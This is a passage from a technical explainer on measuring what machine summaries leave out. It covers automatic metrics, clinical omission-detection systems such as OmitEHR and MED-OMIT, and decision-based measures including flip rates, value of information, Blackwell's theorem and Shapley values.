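All these correlations are with people's opinions of the text. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) instead compared metrics with how well people did tasks using the text. The 4,000 texts were 400 news articles, a human summary of each, and summaries by eight systems, including GPT-3. Graduate students used them to answer questions, assign topic labels to articles, and rate how similar two articles were. No student saw two versions of the same article within a task.

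The students labelled topics about as accurately from summaries as from full articles, in less than half the time. But when they answered questions that came from the full article, students with the article gave an exactly correct answer 51% of the time, compared with 24% for students with a summary.

Pu and colleagues then checked whether 14 automatic metrics gave higher scores to the systems whose summaries had helped people more. The table gives the correlations for five of them. Embedding Average compares the average embedding of the words in each text, and CIDEr compares word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones.

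| Metric | Answering questions | Labelling topics | Rating similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Embedding Average | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| CIDEr | 0.82 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

These figures use exact answers to questions about the full article, exact topic labels, and the correlation between the students' similarity ratings and the correct ones. The 14 metrics' correlations with all the measures of question answering were between 0.75 and 0.99. Some of this agreement came from the study's method, because one set of questions came from the human summaries that most of the metrics also used as references, and the researchers marked answers by comparing words. But the correlations were also above 0.8 for questions about the full article.

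The study shows that a summary's usefulness depends on the task. GPT-3's summaries conveyed the main point but often left out details, so they ranked second for labelling topics and second to last for answering questions, and no single score could be right about both tasks. The study covered only eight systems, so the lower correlations are very uncertain and don't show that ROUGE-1 is useless for predicting how well people label topics.

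Pu and colleagues also report that correlations were much lower across individual summaries than across systems. This seriously limits the metrics' usefulness for finding consequential omissions, because the doctor with the sore-throat patient is reading only one summary and gains little from knowing that the system does well on average.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. It used short news articles and systems from 2022 or earlier, and its tasks had no consequences for the people doing them. It didn't test the newer judges or FineSurE. It compared metrics with how well people performed tasks, which is still less common than comparing them with people's ratings.

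### Why developers still use these metrics

Cost is a large part of why people use automatic metrics. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies in their larger test would have cost about $26,000. Their automatic version of the check estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%. A developer who changes a summariser every week can rerun a metric after each change, but could hardly convene a panel of doctors that often.

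The metrics are also repeatable. ROUGE always returns the same score for the same texts. Judges vary more, but the eight versions that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time. Repeatability makes it easier to notice that a new version has become worse, provided the metric measures what got worse.

Automatic checks can often detect fabrication. The best of the eight judges detected 51% of the errors in a set of medical texts labelled by physicians, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, without a source to check them against. On a benchmark of six datasets, the better SummaC method scored 74%, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Neither is good enough to replace a careful reader, but both can help that reader choose which summaries to check again.

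Judges can also assess a summary's overall content well. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five language models compared human-written summaries with summaries written by the same five models. The models preferred the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and rated them as more informative and more faithful, as human evaluators had done. This counts against the worry that judges favour machine-written text. It is also consistent with the poor results on omissions, because a judge can tell that one summary is more informative without being able to tell that a particular fact is missing from another.

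Using a faithfulness score alone to choose between systems is risky because a summariser that leaves out anything difficult or uncertain can score better than one that includes it. Every additional statement is another chance to be wrong. The caveats in the Lockheed Martin call were uncertain statements, and a summary without them could have had a perfect faithfulness score.

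## How can a program find what a summary left out?

To find important omissions, a program has to assess the salience of each piece of the source and check whether the summary covers it. If it checked only coverage, it would list the sore-throat patient's reading glasses and library job as omissions alongside her reaction to penicillin. Assessing salience alone would identify the important facts but not which ones were missing.

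Coverage is easier to test, because a researcher who deletes something on purpose knows that it is gone.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find omissions without having to judge their importance. Models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software code). Answers were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model could not do well by listing the whole document.

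The best of the 14 models at noticing deletions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code. The three models also tested on additions were much better at noticing those. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, these models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each word to other words in the input. A deleted line leaves no words for the model to relate to the rest. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by an average of 35.7%, which supports this explanation. Markers can't help check a real summary, because whoever placed them would already have to know where the gaps were.

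The 14 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

An ordinary file-comparison program could find all these deletions because the remaining lines are unchanged, but it would not work on a summary, which rewords the source.

### Checking facts one at a time

Language-model judges did little better than chance when Fox and colleagues asked them whether anything was missing from a clinical note. The same researchers got better results by replacing that open question with a series of narrow ones:

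1. A model that sees only the transcript lists the clinically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline caught 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. The best of the scoring judges caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. The pipeline caught 39.7% of the notes that lacked a critical fact.

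A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them caught more of the notes with omissions than the pipeline did. When allowed to reason before answering, the model caught 36.9% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth of the pipeline's cost for a consultation with one note. But it returned only a score, whereas the pipeline identified the missing fact.

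The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised this to 79%.

Averaging those verdicts into a coverage score makes them much less useful for finding omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. In one subset of the notes, a cut-off on the score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

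The rule works only if the severity grades are good. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to facts graded as "supporting", it caught 59% of the flawed notes but also flagged 36% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave such facts out.

In 57 cases, the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline's rule caught none of these deletions, and the single prompt caught four. Some of them are hardly omissions, because the fact is still in the note, but a doctor who reads only the medication list could miss it.

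The test may overstate the pipeline's accuracy, because Fox and colleagues made the flawed notes in a similar way, by listing facts from transcripts and deleting one. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Real notes from commercial AI scribes were harder to judge. The single prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below a perfect 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no verified error scored a 10, so a hospital would have to set its own cut-off.

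### Changing the source and watching the summary

Karkehabadi and colleagues measure how well a summary covers its source without having a model judge it. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes.

A language model can assign a probability to every token of an existing text, given what comes before it. Suppose a speaker in a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the summary repeats the figure. If someone changes the figure in the transcript to "nearly two thirds", the model assigns a lower probability to "three quarters" in the summary. The probability of a summary with only "a large share" should change less.

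The method first calculates the average log-probability of the summary's tokens:

ℓ(summary | source) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token t | source, earlier summary tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the summary, and the sum runs over all of them. The summary stays the same while the source changes:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Omission score = −(average Δ over the alterations)

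A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact. In the schools example, three alterations lowered the average log-probability of the precise summary by 0.081 more than they lowered that of the vague summary.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with up to three alterations for each fact. They report AUROC (another name for the AUC used above), which here measures how often a summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best existing method they tried.

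The score responds to the particular fact. With a single alteration, the AUROC was between 0.713 and 0.779. It fell to about 0.54 when the researchers shuffled the alterations so that they no longer matched the facts, and to about 0.5 when they deleted an unrelated passage. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it, so finding a plausible replacement may not be worth the effort.

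The score also depends on wording. Replacing a phrase in the source with a synonym can make the summary less likely even though the fact is the same. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such rewordings, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary gave 0.609. Much of the original advantage may therefore come from shared vocabulary. The adjustment could remove too much, though. When a summary quotes a fact, rewording that fact in the source changes the summary's likelihood partly because the summary contains the fact.

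An automated audit found mistakes in how 12 of the 80 pairs were constructed, but excluding those pairs changed the results very little. The more serious limits are practical, because the method needs access to a model's token probabilities and someone has to choose the facts to test.

### Looking for gaps in meaning

EmbedKDECheck, which Achir Oukelmoun and colleagues introduced in 2025 for medical summaries, looks for omissions without needing anyone to choose facts. It converts passages of the source and the summary into embeddings, then uses kernel density estimation, a statistical technique for finding where points cluster, to flag parts of the source with little of the summary nearby.

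This takes little computation, but *OmitEHR* points out that it does not account for clinical importance. An unmentioned hobby could stand out as clearly as an unmentioned allergy. Closeness in meaning is also a loose test of coverage, because "three quarters of schools" and "a large share of schools" would pass it even though only the first gives the figure.

Karkehabadi and colleagues' own version of EmbedKDECheck detected lost details no better than chance on their pairs, with an AUROC of 0.501. This result doesn't show how well the original finds whole missing topics in medical records, which is a more natural use for it.

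### Learning salience from past summaries

*OmitEHR* uses a large record that hospitals already have of what clinicians think belongs in a summary. When a patient goes home, a clinician writes a "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The Stanford University team behind *OmitEHR* collected 5,000 of these, along with the notes from each stay, which came to 2.9 million sentences.

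GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, compared every sentence in the notes with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The summary makes no claim that this sentence supports | 63.5% |
| 1 | The sentence supports a claim in the summary but adds a detail, such as a value or date | 30.5% |
| 2 | The summary states the same fact | 5.9% |

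The labels are imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences agreed with each other on 81% of them, and GPT-5 mini agreed with each clinician on about 70%.

The team then trained a smaller model to estimate the probability that a sentence would get a 1 or a 2, using its wording, its position in the notes, how often it recurs and the sentences around it. For a new patient, this model ranks the sentences by that probability. A language model checks the top 100 against the machine-written summary, using the same three labels. *OmitEHR* reports the sentences that get a 0, highest-ranked first. For the 25 summaries that clinicians later reviewed, about a quarter of the top 100 sentences got a 0.

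Ranking with a small model keeps the cost down, because the large model reads only 100 sentences however long the record is. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Having a large model score every sentence cost about six times as much.

The program also missed sentences because it checked only the top 100. On average, these included just 52% of the sentences that GPT-5 mini had labelled 1 or 2. Raising the limit to 200 would include 76%.

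The three-way label can also hide missing details. If the notes say that a patient took 40 milligrams of a drug and the summary gives only the drug's name, the sentence gets a 1 and *OmitEHR* treats it as covered. COVERAGE-TRACE is better suited to finding such omissions, provided that someone specifies where to check.

### The clinicians' review

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of the 25 summaries, without knowing which program had proposed each one. The competing pipeline used the same coverage check as *OmitEHR* but judged the importance of every sentence with GPT-5 mini.

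| | *OmitEHR* | Full language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The gap between *OmitEHR* and the other pipeline is widest for omissions that both clinicians confirmed, so one lenient reviewer is unlikely to have produced it. *OmitEHR*'s advantage came from lower-ranked candidates. Among top-ranked candidates, at least one clinician confirmed 48% of *OmitEHR*'s and 52% of the other pipeline's.

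It is less clear that learned salience is better than a language model's judgement in general. *OmitEHR* ranked sentences better than GPT-5 mini when the test used GPT-5 mini's labels, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.806. On the 300 sentences that clinicians labelled, GPT-5 mini scored higher, 0.857 against 0.820, although the difference could be due to chance. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini might also have done better in the review.

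The review has two other weaknesses. The clinicians read a short machine-written explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them. They also saw no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, so the study's results can't be used to estimate how often they would confirm a false candidate.

Most of the mistakes were about salience. At least one clinician rejected 179 of *OmitEHR*'s 250 candidates. For 146 of those, a clinician's reason was that the information was not important enough, and for 66 it was that the summary already covered it. (A candidate could have both reasons.)

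The team measured how many of the proposed omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the program missed. Measuring that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences for each patient. A hospital therefore cannot treat a summary as complete just because *OmitEHR* finds no omissions.

### Do models and people agree on what matters?

A program that asks a language model to judge which information is most important depends on the model sharing its users' priorities. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) studied the priorities of 13 models by having them summarise trial abstracts, two kinds of section from scientific papers, and meeting transcripts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The researchers tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each summary, such as "What was the main intervention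 used in the study?" The questions that even the shortest summaries answered showed which information the model prioritised.

Each model was very consistent from one run to the next, but its priorities correlated only weakly with importance ratings by 18 experts. The highest correlation for any model was 0.35. Physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the maximum rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5.

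Asking the models to rate the questions directly worked better than inferring their priorities from their summaries. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.53 for direct ratings and 0.25 for inferred priorities. A summariser may therefore leave out something it would rate as important if asked, which is a reason to run a separate check even with the same model.

The experts did not agree closely with one another either. The average correlation between two experts was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trials, 0.26 for related-work sections in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. Across the four document types, GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' at least as well as the experts' matched each other. But the experts were rating general questions about a type of document, and they might have agreed more about the facts in a particular document.

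For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees answer exam-style questions about patients and then label each sentence of the patient's description by its relevance to the answer. The final collection has 1,300 questions, with labels only from trainees who answered correctly. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, matched the trainees' labels on 47.7% of the sentences.

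Hao and colleagues estimated which sentences contributed most to each of three open models' answers. Agreement with the trainees ranged from 44.9% to 65.9%. The models often focused on an extreme laboratory value that was irrelevant to the question, and sometimes missed subtle clues that the trainees had marked.

A model that disagrees with the trainees about which sentences are relevant may still be right. Most of the models answered more accurately when the researchers removed the sentences that trainees had marked as irrelevant or of low relevance, which suggests that the trainees were generally right. But Qwen 72B sometimes did worse without those sentences, so some of them may have been useful to it.

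All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may match experts better, but they can't match every expert where the experts disagree.

### What past summaries leave out

Learning from clinicians' summaries avoids relying on a model's judgment, but the model trained on them also learns the clinicians' habits. Occasional lapses should do little harm. If one doctor forgets to mention an allergy and hundreds of others remember, the model will still learn to rank allergies highly. Shared habits are harder to correct. If doctors rarely record where a patient has been on holiday, the model will learn to rank a trip to Vermont low, even for a patient who might have Lyme disease.

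Past summaries also show only what their writers included, not what the next doctor did with the information or would have done without it.

*OmitEHR* suggests adapting the ranking to the reader's specialty and clinical question. This would help with the optician who has no use for an allergy list, but the model would still be predicting what someone would write. *CARE*, a related 2026 system, has language models score both importance and coverage, so it does not depend on past summaries, but importance is still a judgement about the text. Schumacher and colleagues weight each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis, which comes closer to measuring consequences.

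## How can a missing fact be scored by its effect on a decision?

To score a missing fact by its effect on a decision, researchers have to compare how a reader responds with and without that fact. They can compare the reader's decisions, the beliefs behind them, or the outcomes that follow, and the same omission can get very different scores depending on which they compare.

### How often the decision changes

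The flip rate compares decisions:

Flip rate = (sources for which the summary leads to a different decision) ÷ (all sources tested)

To score one fact, a researcher can apply the same formula to two versions of each summary, one with the fact and one without.

Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, define a good summary by its effect on decisions. In their example, a political adviser's briefing succeeds if the politician who reads it makes the same decisions as he or she would have made from the original text. In their experiments, they replaced the politician with programs that label texts, for instance by sentiment or emotion, and counted how often a program gave the summary a different label from the source.

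A reader may decide differently on reading the same text twice, so the summary doesn't cause every flip. The noise floor is the flip rate when one reader decides twice from the unchanged source, or when two comparable readers each decide once. Lee and colleagues had their model readers reread company filings and earnings calls, and the decision changed for about 6% to 7% of documents. The floor should be measured with the same arrangement of readers as the experiment. If one doctor reads the records and another reads the summaries, the floor has to come from two doctors reading the same records, because they will probably disagree more often than one doctor would change her decision on rereading.

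Subtracting the floor from the flip rate gives only a rough estimate of how many flips the summary caused, because chance can hide a flip as well as create one. For example, a summary may push a reader from "buy" towards "hold", but the reader may still answer "buy" by chance.

### How far the reader's beliefs move

An omission can make a reader less confident without changing the decision. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had each model reader give probabilities for three views of a company's shares: bearish, neutral and bullish. They compared the probabilities from the source with those from the summary using the total variation distance:

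Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |probability from summary − probability from source|

The sum runs over the three options. Suppose the source leads to probabilities of 20% bearish, 20% neutral and 60% bullish, and the summary leads to 20%, 35% and 45%. The differences are 0, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30, so the distance is half that, 0.15. The formula halves the sum because any probability one option loses is gained by another and would otherwise be counted twice. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no option has a probability above zero in both. In this example "bullish" is still the most likely option, so the flip rate would not count the difference.

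The size of a change in belief does not determine whether the decision changes. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Leaving it at home loses 100 points if it rains, and taking it loses 50 points if the day is dry. The other two outcomes lose nothing. With these numbers, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in three.

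Suppose a summary of the weather forecast omits a storm warning, so the reader thinks the chance of rain is 40% instead of 90%. The distance between the two estimates is 0.5, but the reader takes an umbrella either way. If another omission lowers the reader's estimate from 36% to 30%, the distance is only 0.06, but the omission makes the reader leave the umbrella at home.

That second mistake is small. At a 36% chance of rain, taking the umbrella loses 32 points on average and leaving it loses 36, so the flip loses an extra 4 points. Decisions flip most easily when the options are almost equally good, which is also when a flip matters least, so counting flips gives a lot of weight to close calls.

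### How much worse the outcome is

The value of information measures the consequences. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, contrasts it with information in Claude Shannon's sense, which is a reduction in uncertainty. Information value, an idea Sheridan credits to Ronald Howard (1966) and others, is the difference between what someone can gain by acting with knowledge of the situation and what they can gain by acting without it:

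Value of a fact = (expected payoff of the best decision with the fact) − (expected payoff of the best decision without it)

The payoff with the fact is an average over everything the fact might turn out to be. The fact's value is the expected loss from deciding without it.

Suppose the doctor is deciding whether to prescribe penicillin, and 5% of patients are allergic to it. Prescribing it is worth +10 if the patient isn't allergic and −100 if the patient is, and not prescribing it is worth 0.

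| | No allergy (95% of patients) | Allergy (5% of patients) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe to everyone | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Prescribe to no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn who is allergic, and prescribe to the rest | +10 | 0 | 9.5 |

Without the fact, the doctor does best by prescribing to everyone, for an expected payoff of 4.5 points per patient. Knowing the fact changes 5% of decisions and raises the expected payoff to 9.5, so the fact is worth 5.0 points per patient.

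Suppose the summary also omits whether the patient prefers capsules or liquid medicine. Half of patients prefer liquid, and giving someone the wrong form reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. A doctor who doesn't know patients' preferences gives everyone capsules, but would switch half of them to liquid after learning what they prefer. This fact flips 50% of decisions, ten times as many as the allergy, but its average value is only 0.05, a hundredth of the allergy's.

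The 5.0 is an average over patients. The woman whose throat swelled loses 100 points because of the missing fact, and a patient with no allergy loses none. Guo and colleagues define separate measures for the average case and for a particular one. The average is the right measure for choosing between summarisers because it accounts for how often each one fails. With a summariser that never mentions allergies, patients lose an average of 5.0 points, whereas with one that misses a tenth of them, they lose 0.5.

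The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a reaction subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100, a doctor without the fact would stop prescribing penicillin. The fact would then be worth 9.5 points, less than twice as much as before, although the reaction is ten times as bad. It would also change 95% of decisions instead of 5%, because it would let the doctor prescribe penicillin to patients who have no allergy.

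It also depends on what the reader already knows, as with the doctor who asks every patient about allergies. Guo and colleagues adjust for this by measuring how much a fact adds to the information already reflected in someone's decisions:

Added value = (best expected payoff using the person's decisions and the fact) − (best expected payoff using the person's decisions alone)

One argument is that any information people use should show up in their decisions, so a researcher doesn't need to know what a doctor was thinking.

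Researchers tested the measure by having 421 people guess house prices, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI model's estimate. The two models were about equally accurate, but only one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. That model could add more to what people knew, and it reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. This is only modest support for the measure, because the difference is small and the researchers had built the information gap into the experiment.

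Flip rates are much easier to obtain than values. A researcher can count flips without knowing what happened to the patient or the share price, but calculating a value requires estimating how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

### Why no single score ranks summaries for every reader

Both the flip rate and the value of information apply to a particular decision. A developer whose summaries go to many kinds of readers might prefer one score that works for all of them, but a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that such a score is generally impossible.

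Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. He proved that this holds if the second source can be produced from the first, perhaps with some added randomness, without observing the world again. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states of the world, such as allergic or not. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the result to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the full theorem, the converse holds for any number of states, so if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second can be produced from the first.

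Economists call the degraded version a garbling. A summary is a garbling of its source because the summariser works only from the source, without examining the patient. As *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains, garbling can only lower a decision's expected payoff or leave it unchanged. An ideal reader therefore cannot expect to do better with the summary than with the source, unless the summariser adds correct information from its training, like the model that supplied the year of the London mayoral election.

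Two summaries of the same source usually can't be ranked this way. Suppose one includes the woman's penicillin reaction but not her lens prescription, and the other does the reverse. Neither contains enough information to produce the other, so each must be better for some decision. The first is more useful to the doctor and the second to the optician. Any score that ranks one above the other will be wrong for one of these readers.

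Blackwell's ranking applies when one summary conveys everything that another does and more. But if both have to fit on one page, adding a fact generally means removing another, so the ranking may not apply. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's standard "quite demanding" and notes that it leaves many sources of information unranked.

Darrin and colleagues nevertheless propose a single score, because developers often don't know what readers will use a summary for. Their score estimates mutual information, which is how much a summary reduces uncertainty about its source. They prove that the error rate on any task lies between two limits, neither of which rises as mutual information increases. These limits can be far apart, so one summary can have higher mutual information than another and still be worse for a particular decision, which is consistent with Blackwell.

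In their experiments, the mutual information score had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.63 with how well summaries preserved the labels from four classifiers. BERTScore did better on all four, at 0.58 to 0.75, though sometimes only slightly. Mutual information did better than BERTScore, 0.81 against 0.61, on a different test of how close each summary's embedding was to its source's.

The amount of information is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that usefulness depends on how much of the preserved information is relevant to the decision. If 5% of patients have a penicillin allergy, learning whether a patient has one provides about 0.29 bits of information. Learning the patient's birth month provides about 3.6 bits but is useless for choosing an antibiotic.

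Alternatively, a researcher can choose a decision and measure the value of each summary for that decision. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) present this approach alongside Blackwell's. If the decision is known but the payoffs are uncertain, the researcher can repeat the calculation with many different payoffs. Guo and colleagues do this to check whether the AI model that adds the most to radiologists' reports on chest X-rays still does so when the payoffs change.

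*Information Satisfaction* (2026) takes some account of who is reading a summary. It uses one scale to rate how well a summary captures the source's key information and another to rate how useful it is to a specific person, given that person's background and needs. The second scale could score the doctor's summary and the optician's summary appropriately. But both scales record opinions about the text, not what the person does after reading it.

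### Why a hurried reader may do better with a summary

Blackwell's result is about an ideal reader with unlimited time. SIPTA's slides from a 2022 summer school on probability, *Conditional probabilities and the value of information*, give the related theorem that it is always better to wait for evidence that might change a decision, provided the evidence is free. A doctor with ten minutes per patient doesn't meet that condition, because reading a forty-page record uses up that time.

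Suppose a doctor skimming the full records finds only a tenth of the penicillin allergies and prescribes penicillin to everyone else. With the payoffs in the table above, the expected payoff is 5.0. A summary that reports nine out of ten allergies raises it to 9.0. A doctor who read every page would get 9.5, so the summary is much better than the full records for a doctor who would skim them, but worse for one who would read them carefully.

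Readers can also misuse information that they do have time to read. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that value of information assumes the best possible use of a signal, while people may misinterpret it or give it too much or too little weight. Guo and colleagues estimated this gap using data from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. Their decisions captured only about 15% of the value of the available information. When they could also see an AI model's predictions, they captured about 30%, although the predictions alone captured about 65%.

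Model readers may have a similar problem with long documents. Lee and colleagues tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They measured accuracy by how closely the predicted ranking of companies matched the ranking of their actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts based on simple summaries were about 13% less accurate than those based on the full documents. When the system instead chose among several candidate summaries by checking them against the source, forecasts were 8.3% more accurate than with the full documents. The full documents contain everything that a faithful summary does, so the forecasting system must have been using them poorly.

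The flip rate cannot tell an improvement like this from a harmful change. The value of information can, if the outcomes are known.

### Facts that overlap

So far, each fact has had its own effect. Real records repeat facts, which makes it harder to assign the effect to a particular one. Suppose the woman's penicillin reaction appears in both a clinic note and a hospital letter, and either is enough to stop the doctor prescribing penicillin.

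| Included in the summary | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 |
| Clinic note only | 9.5 |
| Hospital letter only | 9.5 |
| Both | 9.5 |

Suppose either of two facts is enough to lead a reader to the same decision. Deleting one of them from a complete summary changes nothing, so a test that deletes facts one at a time would give both a score of zero. Deleting both reverses the decision and lowers the result by 5.0 points. Adding them one at a time to an empty summary overstates their combined value, because each scores 5.0, for a total of 10.0.

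*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that researchers can overlook a piece of information if they ignore its value in combination with others, and uses the Shapley value to take combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 for dividing credit among the members of a group. It considers every order in which someone could add the facts to an empty summary, and averages how much each fact improves the score when its turn comes:

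Shapley value of a fact = Σ [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(A plus the fact) − v(A) ]

Here n is the number of facts, A is a set of facts that does not include the one in question, |A| is the number of facts in A, and v is the score of a summary that contains only the facts in A. The sum runs over every possible A.

Two facts can come in two orders. The clinic note is worth 5.0 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The hospital letter also gets 2.5. Shapley values always add up to the total, a property called efficiency. Facts that contribute equally also get equal credit, which is called symmetry.

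An editor can't tell from an equal split whether to include both facts or just one. Suppose a doctor would test for Lyme disease only after learning about both a rash and a trip to Vermont. Those two facts also get half the credit each, but the summary needs both, whereas it needs only one of the two records of the allergy.

Facts that cancel each other out are a worse problem. The earlier investor's summary dropped both a profit warning and a large new contract. If the score is 1 when her decision matches the one from the source and 0 when it doesn't, adding either fact back first lowers the score by 1, and adding it back second raises it by 1. These changes average to zero, so both facts have a Shapley value of zero even though each can flip the decision.

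The number of combinations also grows quickly. A typical consultation in Fox and colleagues' study has about 39 relevant facts, which allows about 550 billion possible summaries. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which facts can be added.

Shapley values divide up whatever score they are given, so the choice of score still matters. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to credit individual product reviews for their contribution to a summary, which a language model scores from 0 to 10 on how well it covers the product's main characteristics. The results indicate which reviews supplied the content, but not which ones would change a shopper's mind.

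### MED-OMIT

MED-OMIT, the metric that Schumacher and colleagues based on a simulated diagnosis, applies to the part of a doctor's note that describes the patient's symptoms and history. The researchers tested it on 118 conversations between doctors and patients, which they cut off before the point where test results or a diagnosis would give the answer away. A language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, carries out each step:

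1. List the facts in the conversation.
2. Identify the facts that the summary omits.
3. Use the conversation to list up to ten possible diagnoses, and label each as probable, possible or unlikely.
4. Grade each fact by its importance to that list. A critical fact gets a weight of 1, an important one gets 0.5, and any other gets 0.1.
5. Group the facts that support each diagnosis, and separately those that count against it. Divide each group by the underlying process in the body, such as inflammation.
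6. Give each fact a uniqueness score of 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of facts in its subgroup.

A fact can belong to several subgroups and so have several uniqueness scores. Its penalty is the highest of these scores and its importance weight. The summary's score is the total for all the omitted facts, so lower is better:

MED-OMIT score = Σ max(importance, uniqueness scores)

In the consultation about fatigue and dizziness, GPT-4's summary omitted five facts. Leaving out the low haemoglobin added a penalty of 1, and leaving out the slightly reduced heart function added 0.5. The trip to Vermont, the two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing problems added 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8.

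The uniqueness score is meant to protect facts that point to an unlikely diagnosis. If Lyme disease had been on the list, and the trip to Vermont had been the only fact in its subgroup, the trip would have had a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1. This works only if the model lists Lyme disease. The only clue to a disease also gets the same penalty however likely or serious the disease is, although both would affect the value of the information.

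Uniqueness also accounts for some redundancy. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each gets a third of a point, much as it would under a Shapley calculation. But the penalty is the higher of uniqueness and importance, so redundancy doesn't reduce it for facts graded as critical. Omitting two critical facts adds 2 points to the penalty, even if either one alone would have been enough for the diagnosis.

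Schumacher and colleagues found the grouping hard to get right. In one case, the model put a patient's lack of chest pain and breathlessness under a bodily process called "NONE". In another, it counted back pain as evidence against fibromyalgia because fibromyalgia usually causes widespread pain.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with MED-OMIT 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating before giving their own and could leave it unchanged. They had no such suggestion when judging whether the summary included the fact. On a separate set of 51 facts, the doctors agreed with one another on importance only 78.4% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because three people have more chances to disagree than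 two.

The near-zero rank correlation with ROUGE mentioned earlier, 0.003, was for GPT-4's summaries. For GPT-3.5's it was −0.24, meaning summaries with more overlap tended to have slightly less serious omissions. The comparison is a little unfair to ROUGE because the reference notes were based on the full conversations, including the diagnosis, while the machine summaries were not.

The study's ranking of models is now outdated. GPT-4 did best, with an average of 3.7 omissions per summary, and Llama 2 70B did worst, with 9.8. GPT-4 was also the judge, which may have helped it.

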